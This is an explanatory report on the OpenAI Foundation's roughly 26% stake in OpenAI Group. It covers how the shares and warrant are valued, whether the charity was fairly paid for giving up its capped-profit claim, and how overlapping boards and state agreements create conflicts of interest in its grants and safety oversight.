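# The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and conflicts of interest in its grants

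## How a charity came to own part of the company it controls

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI Group, the business that develops and sells the chatbot ChatGPT. The Foundation began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has also owned shares in the company, initially about 26%, which make up almost all of its wealth. It has pledged $25 billion to disease research and to what it calls AI resilience, a programme on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

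A university laboratory might ask the Foundation for a grant to test whether OpenAI's newest model will help a novice carry out a cyberattack, and promise to publish the results whatever they are. Bad results could delay a product, drive off customers or attract regulators, and any of these would tend to lower the price of the shares that fund the Foundation's grants. The test may be exactly what a charity devoted to safe AI should fund, but the people deciding whether to fund it would be putting the charity's own assets at risk.

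The laboratory is hypothetical, but Not For Private Gain raised the same worry in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The campaign, by a former OpenAI employee and several public-interest advocates, warned that OpenAI might be biased against valuable safety research that could expose risks in its own models, and might favour job-training schemes that teach people to use ChatGPT. It gave these as examples of what could happen and did not allege that either had happened.

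### Charities, shares and public benefit corporations

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its holder gains when the company's value rises, loses when it falls, and can usually vote on some matters, such as who sits on the board. The directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

A charity has no shareholders, and nobody may take its surplus as profit. Its directors owe their loyalty to its stated purpose and the public that purpose serves. The public cannot vote out a charity's board, so US states rely largely on their attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, to police charities. Delaware's attorney general oversees OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation, and California's does because it operates there.

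A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of other people the business affects and a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain points out that only shareholders can take action if the directors neglect that purpose, which makes the duty weaker than it may sound. OpenAI Group took this form in 2025, but on safety and security its directors must consider only the mission, a condition that the two attorneys general imposed. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the same person may owe undivided loyalty to the mission in a Foundation meeting and have to balance it against investors' returns in a company meeting.

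### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit and did not plan for it to own part of a company. *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015) described a nonprofit that would advance AI for the benefit of humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk. OpenAI said it chose to be a nonprofit because researchers free from financial obligations could concentrate better on doing good. It was in effect making an argument about conflicts of interest, in which having no financial stake was an advantage.

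Donors committed $1 billion, but *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) reports only $137 million in cash donations, plus credits and discounts for cloud computing. By 2019 the laboratory had concluded that progress depended on enormous amounts of computing power. That year it estimated that it would need about $10 billion, more than donations would cover, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

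OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019), in *OpenAI LP*, called the new entity a "capped-profit" company. Each investor negotiated a maximum return in advance. In the first round this was 100 times the investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff, so by its own forecast most of the wealth from AGI would go to the charity.

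The 2019 arrangement also allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts to investors. These limits did not address the nonprofit's own financial interest. That interest was less pressing then, because the nonprofit had done little grant-making and would receive most of its potential gains only if the company earned enough to exceed its caps on investors' returns.

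It is hard to say how much the charity would ever have received, because OpenAI did not publish the later caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects press findings, cites reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap would double in about four years, reducing the charity's share of any given total profit.

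### The plan to end nonprofit control, and its reversal

ChatGPT came out in 2022 and turned the laboratory into a large consumer business. The nonprofit's board still formally controlled the company, and in 2023 it dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would receive shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued mainly that it needed to raise more money than it had imagined. It said that its rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and that investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares without unusual conditions. It also argued that the existing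 structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the company.

Under this plan, the charity would have depended on OpenAI's share price and lost its power to restrain the company. Opponents focused on the loss of control. *An Open Letter*, published by Not For Private Gain in April 2025, urged the attorneys general to protect the nonprofit's purpose on the public's behalf and objected that OpenAI had never explained how the change would advance that purpose.

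On 5 May 2025 the company changed course and announced, in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025), that the nonprofit would keep control. It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the attorneys general a more active role, crediting the change to their "engagement and prompting".

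OpenAI dropped the profit caps. In a letter to employees that accompanied the announcement, Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. Everyone, including the nonprofit, would now hold ordinary stock. This mattered at least as much for the Foundation's later grants as the decision on control. The charity gave up a claim on profits above the caps, which might have paid an enormous amount or nothing, and took shares whose value rises and falls with investors' expectations for OpenAI.

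People disagree about whether the charity got a fair price. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's view that a fair exchange would have left the charity with more than half of the company. OpenAI replied that the charity would also hold a warrant, a right to receive more shares later if the share price rises far enough.

The company completed the restructuring, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft then held roughly 27% of the company, slightly more than the Foundation, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors. Neither attorney general went to court to stop the deal, though both attached conditions.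 Not For Private Gain judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

OpenAI presents the charity's dependence on the company as a strength. Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the stake would be worth more as the company succeeded, and that the nonprofit would spend the proceeds on its philanthropy. Critics see the same dependence as a conflict of interest, because some of the work that a safety-minded charity might fund could hurt the company and so shrink the charity's own budget.

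### Musk v. OpenAI

In 2024, Musk brought the most prominent legal challenge to OpenAI's turn to profit. He had left the nonprofit's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of abandoning a shared commitment to keep it a nonprofit. He claimed breach of charitable trust (misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that he wanted $150 billion in damages redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have control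 and wanted to help his own company.

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the case. The jurors had stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The ruling therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust, and it neither vindicates the restructuring nor supports Musk's allegations. Before the verdict, a *Fortune* journalist whom Goldman quotes had written that most legal analysts thought Musk's case weak. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western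 states. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the date the deadline ran out was a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

The suit concerned how OpenAI became a commercial business, so a ruling on the merits would not have shown whether the Foundation chooses its grants fairly.

### What a conflict of interest is

*The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that people reasonably believe to create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the activity, such as a patient's health, and the secondary interest is typically money. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson's work underlies much of the thinking about industry money in medicine. His definition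 is narrower than the everyday use of the term, which people often hear as an accusation. In his view, there is usually nothing wrong with wanting the money, so long as it does not outweigh the primary interest in professional decisions.

The Foundation's primary interest is its mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its secondary interest is the value of its OpenAI shares. A defender could object that the analogy with medicine fails because a doctor who owns stock in a drug company keeps the gains, whereas the Foundation must spend its gains on charitable work. On this view, a fall in the share price leaves less money for disease research, and a conscientious director should take that into account.

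The objection has some force. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter in a National Academies report on medicine, separates conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties collide and neither clearly outranks the other. But a charity's wealth is a means to its mission and ranks below it. In rare cases, a grant may do so little good and so much harm to the Foundation's other work that a director loyal only to the mission would refuse it. But the director would have to guess how much the research might hurt the share price and how much it might help the public, and a financial interest can easily bias such guesses.

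Suppose the Foundation turns down the laboratory's request. If its staff did so to protect the share price, the decision was biased. Showing this would take evidence of their reasons, such as an email or a reviewer's high ranking that somebody overrode without explanation. If they refused because the laboratory's methods were weak, the decision was sound, but there was still a risk of bias, as there would have been had they said yes. That risk comes from the shares and the staff's freedom to choose, so an observer can establish it without knowing anyone's motives. Someone who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether it was biased. The resulting suspicion is an appearance of bias, and it may be mistaken.

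Thompson dislikes rules that tell professionals to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. Contrasting apparent with actual conflicts suggests that no conflict exists until somebody has behaved badly, which defeats the purpose of rules about risk. It also invites accusations based only on a hunch. He would instead ask what reasonable people would conclude from the relevant public facts and from experience of similar cases.

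Thompson argues for considering the circumstances of a decision, not just the decision itself, because outsiders can rarely reconstruct motives and decision-makers do not always know their own. The people affected often cannot assess the decision, or can do so only after the damage is done. Grant decisions are even harder to assess, because an unfunded study leaves no results to examine. Thompson adds that peer review is better at checking particular projects than the direction of research as a whole. A foundation could make only defensible grants and still avoid funding research on one kind of question.

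Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. According to Thompson, a conflict is more likely to distort judgement when the sum at stake is large relative to the institution's budget, when the relationship is long and close, and when the decision-maker has wide discretion. It does more harm when the primary interest is very important, when the effects spread widely, and when no independent person reviews the decision. The Foundation's conflict is severe by at least two of these measures, because its shares are nearly everything it owns and it controls the company that issued them. However, Thompson accepts that an institution may sometimes have to tolerate a conflict because the same relationship advances its primary purpose. OpenAI can fairly make this argument, since the Foundation could not have pledged $25 billion without the shares.

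## What the Foundation owns and what it is worth

When the recapitalisation closed in October 2025, the Foundation held a 26% stake in OpenAI Group in ordinary shares. It also received a warrant that may give it more shares in about 2040, and it kept the right to choose the company's directors. The warrant could become very valuable or expire worthless, and the right to choose directors has no market price.

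That right comes with a special class of shares, Class N common stock. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which sets out the terms on which the state agreed not to oppose the deal, lets only the Foundation's board decide to give up those shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to create most other kinds of shares that carry a vote for directors. If OpenAI Group sells stock to new investors, the Foundation will therefore own a smaller percentage of the company but keep the same control over it.

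### The value of the shares

OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at $130 billion, which is 26% of about $500 billion, the value investors then placed on the whole company. Much of this wealth is not cash that the Foundation can give away, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The calculation applies the price some investors paid for a small part of the company to every share the Foundation owns. If the Foundation tried to sell all its shares at once, it would probably get less.

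In its tax filing for 2025, which The New York Times obtained, the Foundation valued its interests in the company at about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to shares. If the Foundation still owned 26% then, the equity figure implies that the company was worth about $539 billion, slightly more than in October. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that the total made the Foundation the richest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

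Investors have since paid much higher prices. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, used a valuation of $852 billion. In November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had raised another $11 billion and might raise up to $9 billion more in the same round. At these valuations, a 26% stake would be worth $222 billion and $325 billion. Both figures are almost certainly too high, because the Foundation's percentage has fallen.

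The Foundation's percentage stake fell through dilution. Suppose a charity owns 26 of a company's 100 shares, and the company sells 17 new shares to investors. The charity still has 26 shares, but out of 117, or about 22%. It is not necessarily poorer, since the company now holds the investors' cash. But anyone who multiplies the new valuation by the old percentage will credit the charity with some of the money the investors put in.

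OpenAI gives the Foundation's percentage only "as of the closing" in October 2025, so the current one has to be estimated. If the $122 billion bought new shares and is included in the $852 billion valuation, the earlier owners kept about 86% of the company, and the Foundation's stake would have fallen from 26% to roughly 22%. The November round was small relative to the company's value and would have changed this very little. Shares that OpenAI issued to employees or used to pay for acquisitions would have reduced the stake further, so 22% is more likely to be too high than too low.

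| Date | Value of the company | Value of the Foundation's shares | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about $500 billion | about $130 billion | 26%, from OpenAI |
| 31 December 2025 | about $539 billion if the stake was still 26% | $140.2 billion | Tax filing, from EconoTimes |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | about $190 billion | Estimate, at 22% |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | about $275 billion | Estimate, at 22% |

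These values depend on investors being right about a company that still loses a great deal of money. Rolfes calculated that the $852 billion valuation required about $100 billion of free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment) in 2030. He thought OpenAI's results in early 2026 did not support that. Business then picked up, and by the end of September annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, 77% more than a year earlier, according to a Financial Times report cited by Deutscher. But the latest price may not be secure either. In December, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that OpenAI had extended the fundraising, also citing the Financial Times.

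A 10% fall from the November price would cut the value of the Foundation's shares by about $27 billion, more than the $25 billion it has pledged to give away. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the Foundation to diversify its assets in case AI valuations collapse.

### How the warrant works

A warrant usually gives its holder the right to buy shares in the future at a price fixed today, which is worth doing only if the market price ends up higher. According to the outline OpenAI has published, the Foundation's warrant lasts 15 years and pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold by the time it expires. The further the price is above that threshold at expiry, the more shares the Foundation receives.

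A tenfold rise in 15 years means average growth of about 16.6% a year. The test applies to the share price, which can grow more slowly than the company's valuation because selling new shares adds to the valuation without raising the price of existing shares. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the valuation grew by a factor of 2.5. If the Foundation has sold no shares, the estimates above imply that the share price grew by a factor of about 2.1. To meet the test, it would have to rise almost fivefold again by 2040.

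The number of shares the warrant covers is undisclosed so, as Rolfes points out, investors cannot work out how much it might dilute them. OpenAI's outline does not give an exact formula either. An example with invented numbers and a common type of formula makes the mechanism easier to understand.

Suppose a share costs 100 when the company grants the warrant, and the threshold is 1,000. The warrant covers W shares. If the final price P is above 1,000, the right to buy each share for 1,000 is worth P − 1,000, so the whole warrant is worth W(P − 1,000). Companies often pay this gain in shares, so that the holder need not find the cash to buy all W of them. Each share is worth P, so the number of extra shares is:

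extra shares = W(P − 1,000)/P

Below the threshold, the holder receives nothing.

| Final share price | Extra shares | Value of the extra shares |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,500 | one third of W | 500 × W |
| 2,000 | half of W | 1,000 × W |

If the warrant covered 300 shares, the Foundation would receive 100 of them at a final price of 1,500 and 150 at a price of 2,000. The number rises with the price but never reaches 300.

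At a final price of 900, the warrant would pay nothing, even though the Foundation's ordinary shares would have risen ninefold, from $130 billion to about $1.2 trillion. At 1,010, slightly above the threshold, the Foundation would receive only about 1% of the shares the warrant covers.

The warrant also gains value when the company's future becomes more uncertain. If the shares were certain to end at 900, the warrant would be worthless. If they were equally likely to end at 0 or 1,800, their expected value would still be 900, but the warrant would have a 50% chance of paying 800 for each share covered, an average of 400. The holder benefits from the good outcome and loses nothing extra in the bad one, because a warrant cannot be worth less than zero.

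A warrant's value before it expires therefore depends heavily on volatility, the size of the swings in the share's price. Under the Black–Scholes formula, a standard method of pricing such rights, the right to buy one share in the illustration is worth about 21 on the day of the grant if annual volatility is 40%, and about 51, or half the price of the share, if it is 60%. Both figures assume an interest rate of 4% and no dividends. A right that would pay nothing today can thus have a high value in accounts, but that value depends heavily on the volatility assumed.

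The $26.8 billion of "rights to shares" in the tax filing is probably this warrant, though there is no direct confirmation. OpenAI lists only two financial parts of the stake, the shares and the warrant, and the filing has two matching parts. 金融界 describes the $167 billion as equity and warrants. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 include a "warrant liability", an obligation to provide shares under a warrant, but did not identify who holds the warrant.

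If the $26.8 billion is the value of the warrant, then on the Black–Scholes assumptions above, the warrant would cover shares worth roughly $50 billion to $130 billion at the end of 2025, or about a tenth to a quarter of the company. The range is wide because the warrant's exact terms and the volatility that the Foundation's valuers assumed are unknown.

OpenAI says that the shares and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. At the closing, Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did. When OpenAI sells new shares, both stakes shrink in the same proportion, so the Foundation will overtake Microsoft only if it receives shares through the warrant, Microsoft sells shares, or one of them makes a new deal with the company.

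### Whether the charity got a fair price

The nonprofit's old claim on profits above the investors' caps worked more like the warrant than like ordinary shares. It would have paid the nonprofit nothing until investors had received their maximum, and all profits after that. The nonprofit exchanged this claim for 26% of every dollar of the company's value and a warrant with a distant threshold.

In the best-known criticism of this exchange, *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the charity's loss at more than $250 billion and saw a plausible case for over $500 billion. He cited the financial columnist Matt Levine, who estimated that the caps allowed investors about $272 billion in total.

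If OpenAI eventually pays its owners $1 trillion, the old caps would have limited investors to $272 billion, by Levine's figure, and left the charity $728 billion. Under the new terms, the charity's 26% of the shares would bring it $260 billion. If OpenAI pays out only $200 billion, the charity would get nothing under the old terms and $52 billion under the new ones. Leaving aside the warrant and later dilution, the charity gets the same amount under both sets of terms when payouts total about $368 billion. The new terms are better for the charity below that level and worse above it.

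Mowshowitz believes that most of the money OpenAI might make is in scenarios where its profits exceed $1 trillion. OpenAI's leaders had encouraged the same belief. He quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz also quotes, estimated that the charity gave up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The journalist Garrison Lovely used the economist Anton Korinek's models of AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, nearly all of which would have gone to the nonprofit. Mowshowitz calls that calculation "deeply silly", though he agrees with its direction.

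His own figures are uncertain too. He thinks Levine's estimate was too low from the start, and OpenAI has raised more money since. The caps may also have been growing. If the reported increase of 20% a year from 2025 applied to all of them, caps totalling $272 billion would reach about $1.7 trillion after ten years. Investors might then have received most of any profits that arrived late. The old claim could have been worth several times $130 billion, but that depends on caps OpenAI has not published and on profits nobody can predict.

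The charity also gained earlier access to money. Under the old terms, it might have waited many years for investors to reach their caps. Taylor, the chair of the board, wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". A charity that wants to prepare society for AGI could reasonably prefer a smaller sum now to a larger one afterwards. This is a good reason to accept some discount, but not a way to determine how large it should have been.

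Supporters can also argue that the old claim was worth less than it looked because the company could not have thrived under the caps. OpenAI had said that investors at the scale it needed wanted ordinary shares. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought that without the change, OpenAI as a whole would have been worth less than the Foundation's 26% stake. Mowshowitz had already argued that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps on old investments. He doubts that people who had invested when the company was worth under $200 billion would have asked for their money back when it was worth $500 billion.

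He concedes that OpenAI may have needed the old investors' consent for other reasons. Microsoft in particular gave up two things in the negotiations: its ability to object to the conversion and its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. How much the charity had to give for such concessions is probably the hardest part of the dispute for an outsider to judge, because that depends on what each party would have done if the talks had failed.

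Mowshowitz suspects that Microsoft got too much. Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft's stake in the for-profit, which had been 32.5% excluding recent funding rounds, would now be about 27%. Mowshowitz reasons that if the 32.5% ignored the nonprofit's rights, giving the nonprofit 26% of the company should have cut Microsoft's stake to about 24%. The difference of three percentage points was worth about $15 billion. But the announcement did not specify whether the 32.5% already allowed for the nonprofit's share. If it did, the recent funding rounds alone could explain the fall to 27%. Mowshowitz says he has no inside information on the point.

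Control also makes the stake harder to price, because buyers normally pay extra for shares that let them run a company. Under the plan of December 2024, the nonprofit would have given up control and could have expected payment for it. In February 2025, while that plan was still under consideration, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board unanimously rejected the bid and said OpenAI was not for sale.

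Musk's bid gave the nonprofit a price from outside the company. The final terms compare well with it, since the Foundation received shares worth $130 billion and kept the power to appoint directors, but this is partly because investors' valuation of OpenAI rose considerably between February and October. Musk also owned a competitor and was suing OpenAI, so his offer may have reflected what it was worth to him to take over or obstruct a rival. The bid is therefore weak evidence of what the profits above the caps were worth to a charity.

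Critics disagree about how much control the Foundation kept. Mowshowitz was angry about the money, but he thought the terms on control were about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to convert. The consumer group Public Citizen thought nonprofit control had already failed. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023, and urged the attorneys general to reject a stake of $100 billion, the minimum OpenAI had announced before the final terms.

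OpenAI says independent financial advisers counselled the Foundation's directors, who approved the terms unanimously. Its account does not name the advisers or give their estimate of the value of what the nonprofit gave up. The unanimous vote is weak evidence that the price was fair, because nearly all of the same directors also sit on the company's board.

Delaware's review carries more weight because the state's Department of Justice hired its own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, which had less reason than OpenAI's advisers to favour the deal. The department made fair financial treatment of the nonprofit one of its three main concerns, and it decided not to object. But its announcement contains no valuation of the old claim, so readers cannot check the reasoning.

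California's decision is weaker evidence of a fair price. The California Attorney General agreed not to object, relying "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told the state, including that the recapitalisation was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The memorandum reserves all of the state's rights, so California could reopen the question if it learned that OpenAI had given it false or incomplete information about the value of the profits above the caps.

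## Who controls the Foundation and the company

The OpenAI Foundation's board formally controls OpenAI. No shareholder elects its directors. The board appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and one of its committees can stop the company from releasing a model. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who are supposed to restrain the company also help run it.

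### Appointing and removing the company's directors

The Foundation's power comes from its Class N shares. As long as it holds them, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. The California Attorney General's memorandum also lists company decisions that require the Foundation's written approval, including selling the company or its main assets, changing its stated public benefit, rewriting its governance guidelines and issuing more Class N shares. Prices, lobbying and hiring executives are not on the list, so the Foundation influences them mainly through its choice of directors.

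Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the company's certificate of incorporation. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve-month period.

The Foundation holds 26% of the shares, less than the third it would need to block a director's removal by itself. If every share counts equally, owners of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote together to overrule it, or about 85% if its stake is now 22%. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Such a vote would be hard to organise, but Not For Private Gain raises the concern that shareholders could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission.

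The campaign also points out that the Foundation's rights could protect the directors themselves. If most directors were loyal mainly to the company, these rights would chiefly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The campaign cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to defend against an unsolicited takeover bid. Musk was bidding for the nonprofit's assets that month.

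### Two boards with mostly the same members

In June 2026, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board, which Taylor chairs as well. In July, the Foundation announced that David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the financial company BNY, were joining both boards. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board only.

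| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Foundation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 8 | 7 | Kolter |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | Kolter |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | Kolter, Christiano |

OpenAI had promised that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board within a year of the recapitalisation, by 28 October 2026. No existing director appears to have done so. Instead, the Foundation appointed Christiano, a newcomer, seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under its agreements with the states, counts him as the second director and accepts that his appointment narrowly met the requirement.

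Delaware and California worded this condition differently. The Delaware Department of Justice required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board. Christiano clearly counts as the second. California's memorandum requires at least one "current" Foundation director, in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means the people who were directors when OpenAI signed in October 2025, one of them should have given up a seat on the company's board. If it means whoever is a director when the year ends, Christiano counts.

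The number of people with duties to both organisations rose from seven in June to nine in September, whereas a transfer would have reduced it.

Christiano does look independent. Until 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government on testing AI models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

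By November he thought there was about a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the next year (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thought AI companies should stop some of their work on algorithms "right now". Such advice could lower OpenAI's share price if investors expected the company to follow it, so he evidently feels free to speak against the Foundation's financial interest. But he has only one of eleven votes at the Foundation and none at the company, where he and Kolter are observers.

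OpenAI says the two boards overlap so much "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. Taylor called the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". A sensible argument for the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards know the business well, whereas a separate charity board might depend on the company's managers for information.

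Not For Private Gain questions whether even well-informed directors acting in good faith can consistently keep the two roles apart. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, although he returned within days and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

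To address divided loyalty, California requires directors who sit on both boards to take an annual course on their duty of loyalty to the mission rather than to private interests. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers teach the course, so a company officer helps train the charity's directors on when to put the company's interests second.

### When directors must ignore shareholders' interests

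On most matters, OpenAI Group's directors balance several interests, but on safety and security California's memorandum requires them to consider "only the Mission" and not "the pecuniary [financial] interests of stockholders or any other interest". Paragraph 6 of Delaware's Statement of No Objection, which Not For Private Gain quotes, uses almost the same words. The rule is a promise to the states and is also written into the company's certificate of incorporation.

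The Foundation is a stockholder, so the rule, taken literally, forbids the company's directors from considering what a delay would cost the Foundation when they decide whether a model is safe to release. This applies even if the Foundation would have spent the money on disease research.

It is less clear which decisions count as safety and security issues. The rule covers everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, but the memorandum does not otherwise define the term. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission. A director might treat opposing a new AI law as ordinary business and weigh the effect on profits.

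The rule also depends on what the mission is. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. But Delaware describes the nonprofit's mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. California's memorandum ties the mission to the wording in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, so a shorter statement elsewhere would not by itself weaken the rule.

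### Independence and notice to the states

Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides who meets this standard. Only independent directors may sit on the company's audit and risk, pay, and nominations committees. The memorandum sets no matching test for the Foundation's board, although OpenAI described all the directors it listed in June except Altman as independent.

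Critics think OpenAI applies the word too generously. *OpenAI Report Card*, using evidence from Musk's lawsuit and press reports, lists directors' interests in companies that deal with OpenAI:

- Altman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI.
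- Taylor is the chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners".

Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total. The review calls this a pattern of self-dealing, and the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation. A director who owns part of a supplier has a personal reason to want OpenAI to keep growing and spending, separate from the value of the Foundation's shares. Owning the stake does not show that the director arranged or voted on a contract.

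California also wanted to hear about major changes before they happened. The Foundation must give the state's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a change to the company's charter that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights
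- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts to review these proposals and charge the Foundation for the cost. The Foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority. Members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

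The notice rules give the state time to act but do not require its approval, so an attorney general who objected might have to go to court. Under California's memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how all of OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require the company to make a model safer or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

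Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get and anything else they receive on safety and security. Christiano is also a member. All the Foundation's other directors sit on the company's board, so any other member of the committee must have duties to both organisations.

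Outsiders cannot easily tell how broad the committee's powers are. The memorandum refers to a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, which was still unpublished when Not For Private Gain examined the restructuring in November 2025. The campaign called for its release and wanted the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time of important decisions, showing that the committee had considered only the mission.

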